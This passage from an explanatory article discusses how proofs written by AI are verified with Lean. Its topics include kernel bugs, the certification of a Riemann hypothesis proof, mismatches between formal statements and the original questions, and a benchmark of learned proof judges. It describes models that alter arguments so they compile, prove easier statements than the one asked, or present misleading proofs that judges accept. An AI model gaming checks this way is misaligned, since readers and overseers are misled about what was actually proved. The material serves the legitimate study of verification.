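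The guarantee also depends on the kernel having no relevant bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug that led the kernel to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. Developers fixed the bug soon after it was reported. An outdated version of an independent checker also accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug.

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that come with proofs of their own. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one of them, con-leche, accepts only collections of definitions and proofs that have a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Errors in the compiler or the software that runs con-leche could still cause it to give a wrong result. A second checker, con-ron, implements the same algorithm in a different programming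 language, so the same compiler error is very unlikely to affect both.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. They checked four things:

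1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
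4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other developers accepted the exported proof.

The checkers read an exported copy that can't run any code, so nothing hidden in the library could interfere with them. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, explains in *Riemann con leche* that the reason for using several checkers is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

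People had to read only the statement, which is short once the zeta function is defined. They didn't have to read 17 million lines or judge whether the argument looked convincing. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on the formal statement the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit this proof. The certification establishes that the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to work on explaining the proof's new ideas.

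### Does the formal statement match the question?

Most questions don't come with a vetted formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of how a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers instead, which include 0 in Lean. That formal statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

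That mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only n = 4, Fermat's argument for that case would prove it, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that doesn't answer the original question.

Such mismatches occur in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of which came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, and a reader would be wrong to assume that it did because the proof was accepted.

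Checking the formal statement can take a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture formally takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions. An AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, where the relevant definitions are in about 5,600 lines. Xena reports having met no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, since a badly misstated version probably couldn't be proved.

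Word problems have the same gap on a smaller scale. The candidate based on a misreading of the fraction problem could include a Lean proof that its equation gives x = 2/3, and Lean would accept the proof even though the equation doesn't match the problem.

If the generator writes both the statement and the proof, sampling can widen the gap between the question asked and the statement proved. Suppose that 1% of its attempts state a hard question correctly and prove it, while 2% prove an easier statement by mistake. Lean accepts both, so two thirds of the accepted candidates answer the wrong question, however many attempts the generator makes. Choosing and vetting one statement before sampling, then requiring every candidate to prove exactly that statement, avoids this problem, as in the third check on the Riemann proof.

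### Written proofs and their translations

Proof checkers also leave a gap when the candidates are proofs in ordinary language. A program could use a model to translate each proof into Lean and return one whose translation passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the model can change the argument to make it compile. A pass then shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be invalid.

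They argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By their account, the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The mismatch is a problem for readers who rely on the written argument, but a Lean proof doesn't need the written version to establish its own formal statement.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it rules out a translator that is always faithful but doesn't show how often translations of ordinary proofs go wrong.

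### Learned scores against Lean's verdicts

Because Lean's verdicts are so reliable, researchers can use them to test learned ones. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, paired correct Lean proofs of competition problems with incorrect ones and asked language models to tell them apart. The benchmark has 250 pairs, 50 for each of five ways of producing a bad proof:

- **Minimal change:** one small edit to a correct proof, such as using the wrong assumption or replacing integers with natural numbers.
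- **Misleading comments:** a failed proof with added comments that defend its reasoning.
- **Python code:** a Python program in place of the Lean proof. It may compute the right answer, but it proves nothing.
- **Forced mistakes:** a proof with errors typical of language models, such as misusing a proof command.
- **Verbose proof:** a long, sophisticated-looking proof that doesn't work.

Lean accepted every correct proof and rejected all the incorrect Lean proofs. The researchers also removed proofs with trivial errors, such as stray symbols.

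Each model judged pairs of proofs, one correct and one incorrect, in two ways. In separate scoring, the model rated each proof without seeing the other, and the correct proof had to get the higher score, so a tie counted as a failure. In direct comparison, the model saw both proofs together, once in each order, and had to choose the correct one both times. Random guessing would pass this second test 25% of the time.

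| Model | Type | Separate scoring | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | general | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 62.0% | 45.7% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | trained judge | 52.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1-70B | trained judge | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | general | 39.8% | 27.6% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | theorem prover | 36.4% | 24.4% |
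| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | theorem prover | 13.7% | 9.4% |

Models trained to write Lean proofs did worst. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that training rewarded these models for writing correct proofs and didn't teach them to find errors. Some of the low scores also come from position bias. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 69.7%.

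The kind of error mattered as much as the model. These are the results for direct comparison:

| Bad proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 46% | 44% | 28% |
| Misleading comments | 52% | 44% | 34% |
| Python code | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Forced mistakes | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| Verbose proof | 60% | 20% | 2% |

The trained judges almost always rejected Python code, which they could recognize without understanding the proof. They did far worse on errors they could detect only by following the argument, and CompassJudger almost never handled verbose proofs correctly.

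The comparison somewhat favors Lean, because Lean's verdicts define the right answers. The setup may also have helped or hurt particular models, since Claude Opus 4.5 generated the bad proofs and was also the most accurate judge. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than the ones tested and may do better. Still, once Lean's kernel has checked a complete proof, a learned score adds no evidence of correctness.

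### Combining learned and external checks

Learned scores remain useful because they can distinguish between failed attempts. Lean rejects a proof that fails only at the last step just as it rejects one that was hopeless from the start. Ulusan and colleagues see this as the main reason to build reward models for formal proofs, since a good one could give credit for partial progress. Lean's kernel would still check whether the finished proof is correct.

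T1, a 2025 method for small language models, combines an external check with a learned score for math problems, as Anthropic did for software patches. The language model writes code to check the calculations in a solution, and a reward model scores the solutions that pass. The code can catch arithmetic errors that a small model would overlook, but it can't detect when a correct calculation uses the wrong equation.

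External checks can also supply training labels. FoVer, another method from 2025, trains process reward models on step labels from Z3 and from Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. These labels are far more reliable than labels estimated from how often a language model completes a solution correctly, and they need no human graders. The guarantee covers only the labels, so the trained model's score for a new solution in ordinary language is still a prediction.

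A check can also guide revision. When Feng and colleagues gave the generator VeriCoT's list of faulty steps and let it try again, the share of solutions that passed rose by an average of 46% in relative terms. The share that both passed and had the right answer rose by 41%, so most of the newly accepted solutions were correct, not just phrased in a way the check accepts. Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT's verdicts to fine-tune a smaller model, which then produced 18% more solutions that passed.

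No external check applies directly to proofs in ordinary language, so developers train models to grade them. *Proof-RM* (2026) is a reward model for whole written proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, uses a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then grades it. Another model checks whether those problems are real, so that training doesn't reward the verifier for inventing them. This makes the grades more trustworthy, but both models can miss the same gap, and an accepted proof is still only probably correct.

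The four kinds of verifier compare as follows:

| Check | What a pass guarantees | Typical false positive | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | A program that fails on an untested input, such as an empty list | Code with known expected outputs |
| Solver with translated reasoning | The translated steps follow from the translated premises | An argument with a false premise, or a rule that lost a condition in translation | Rules, schedules and other reasoning that fits the solver's logic |
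| Proof checker | The formal statement is a theorem, provided the checker is sound | A valid proof of a different or easier statement | Mathematics and software with a formal specification |
| Learned score | Only that the score is above the threshold or higher than the others | A polished solution with a subtle error | Almost any text |
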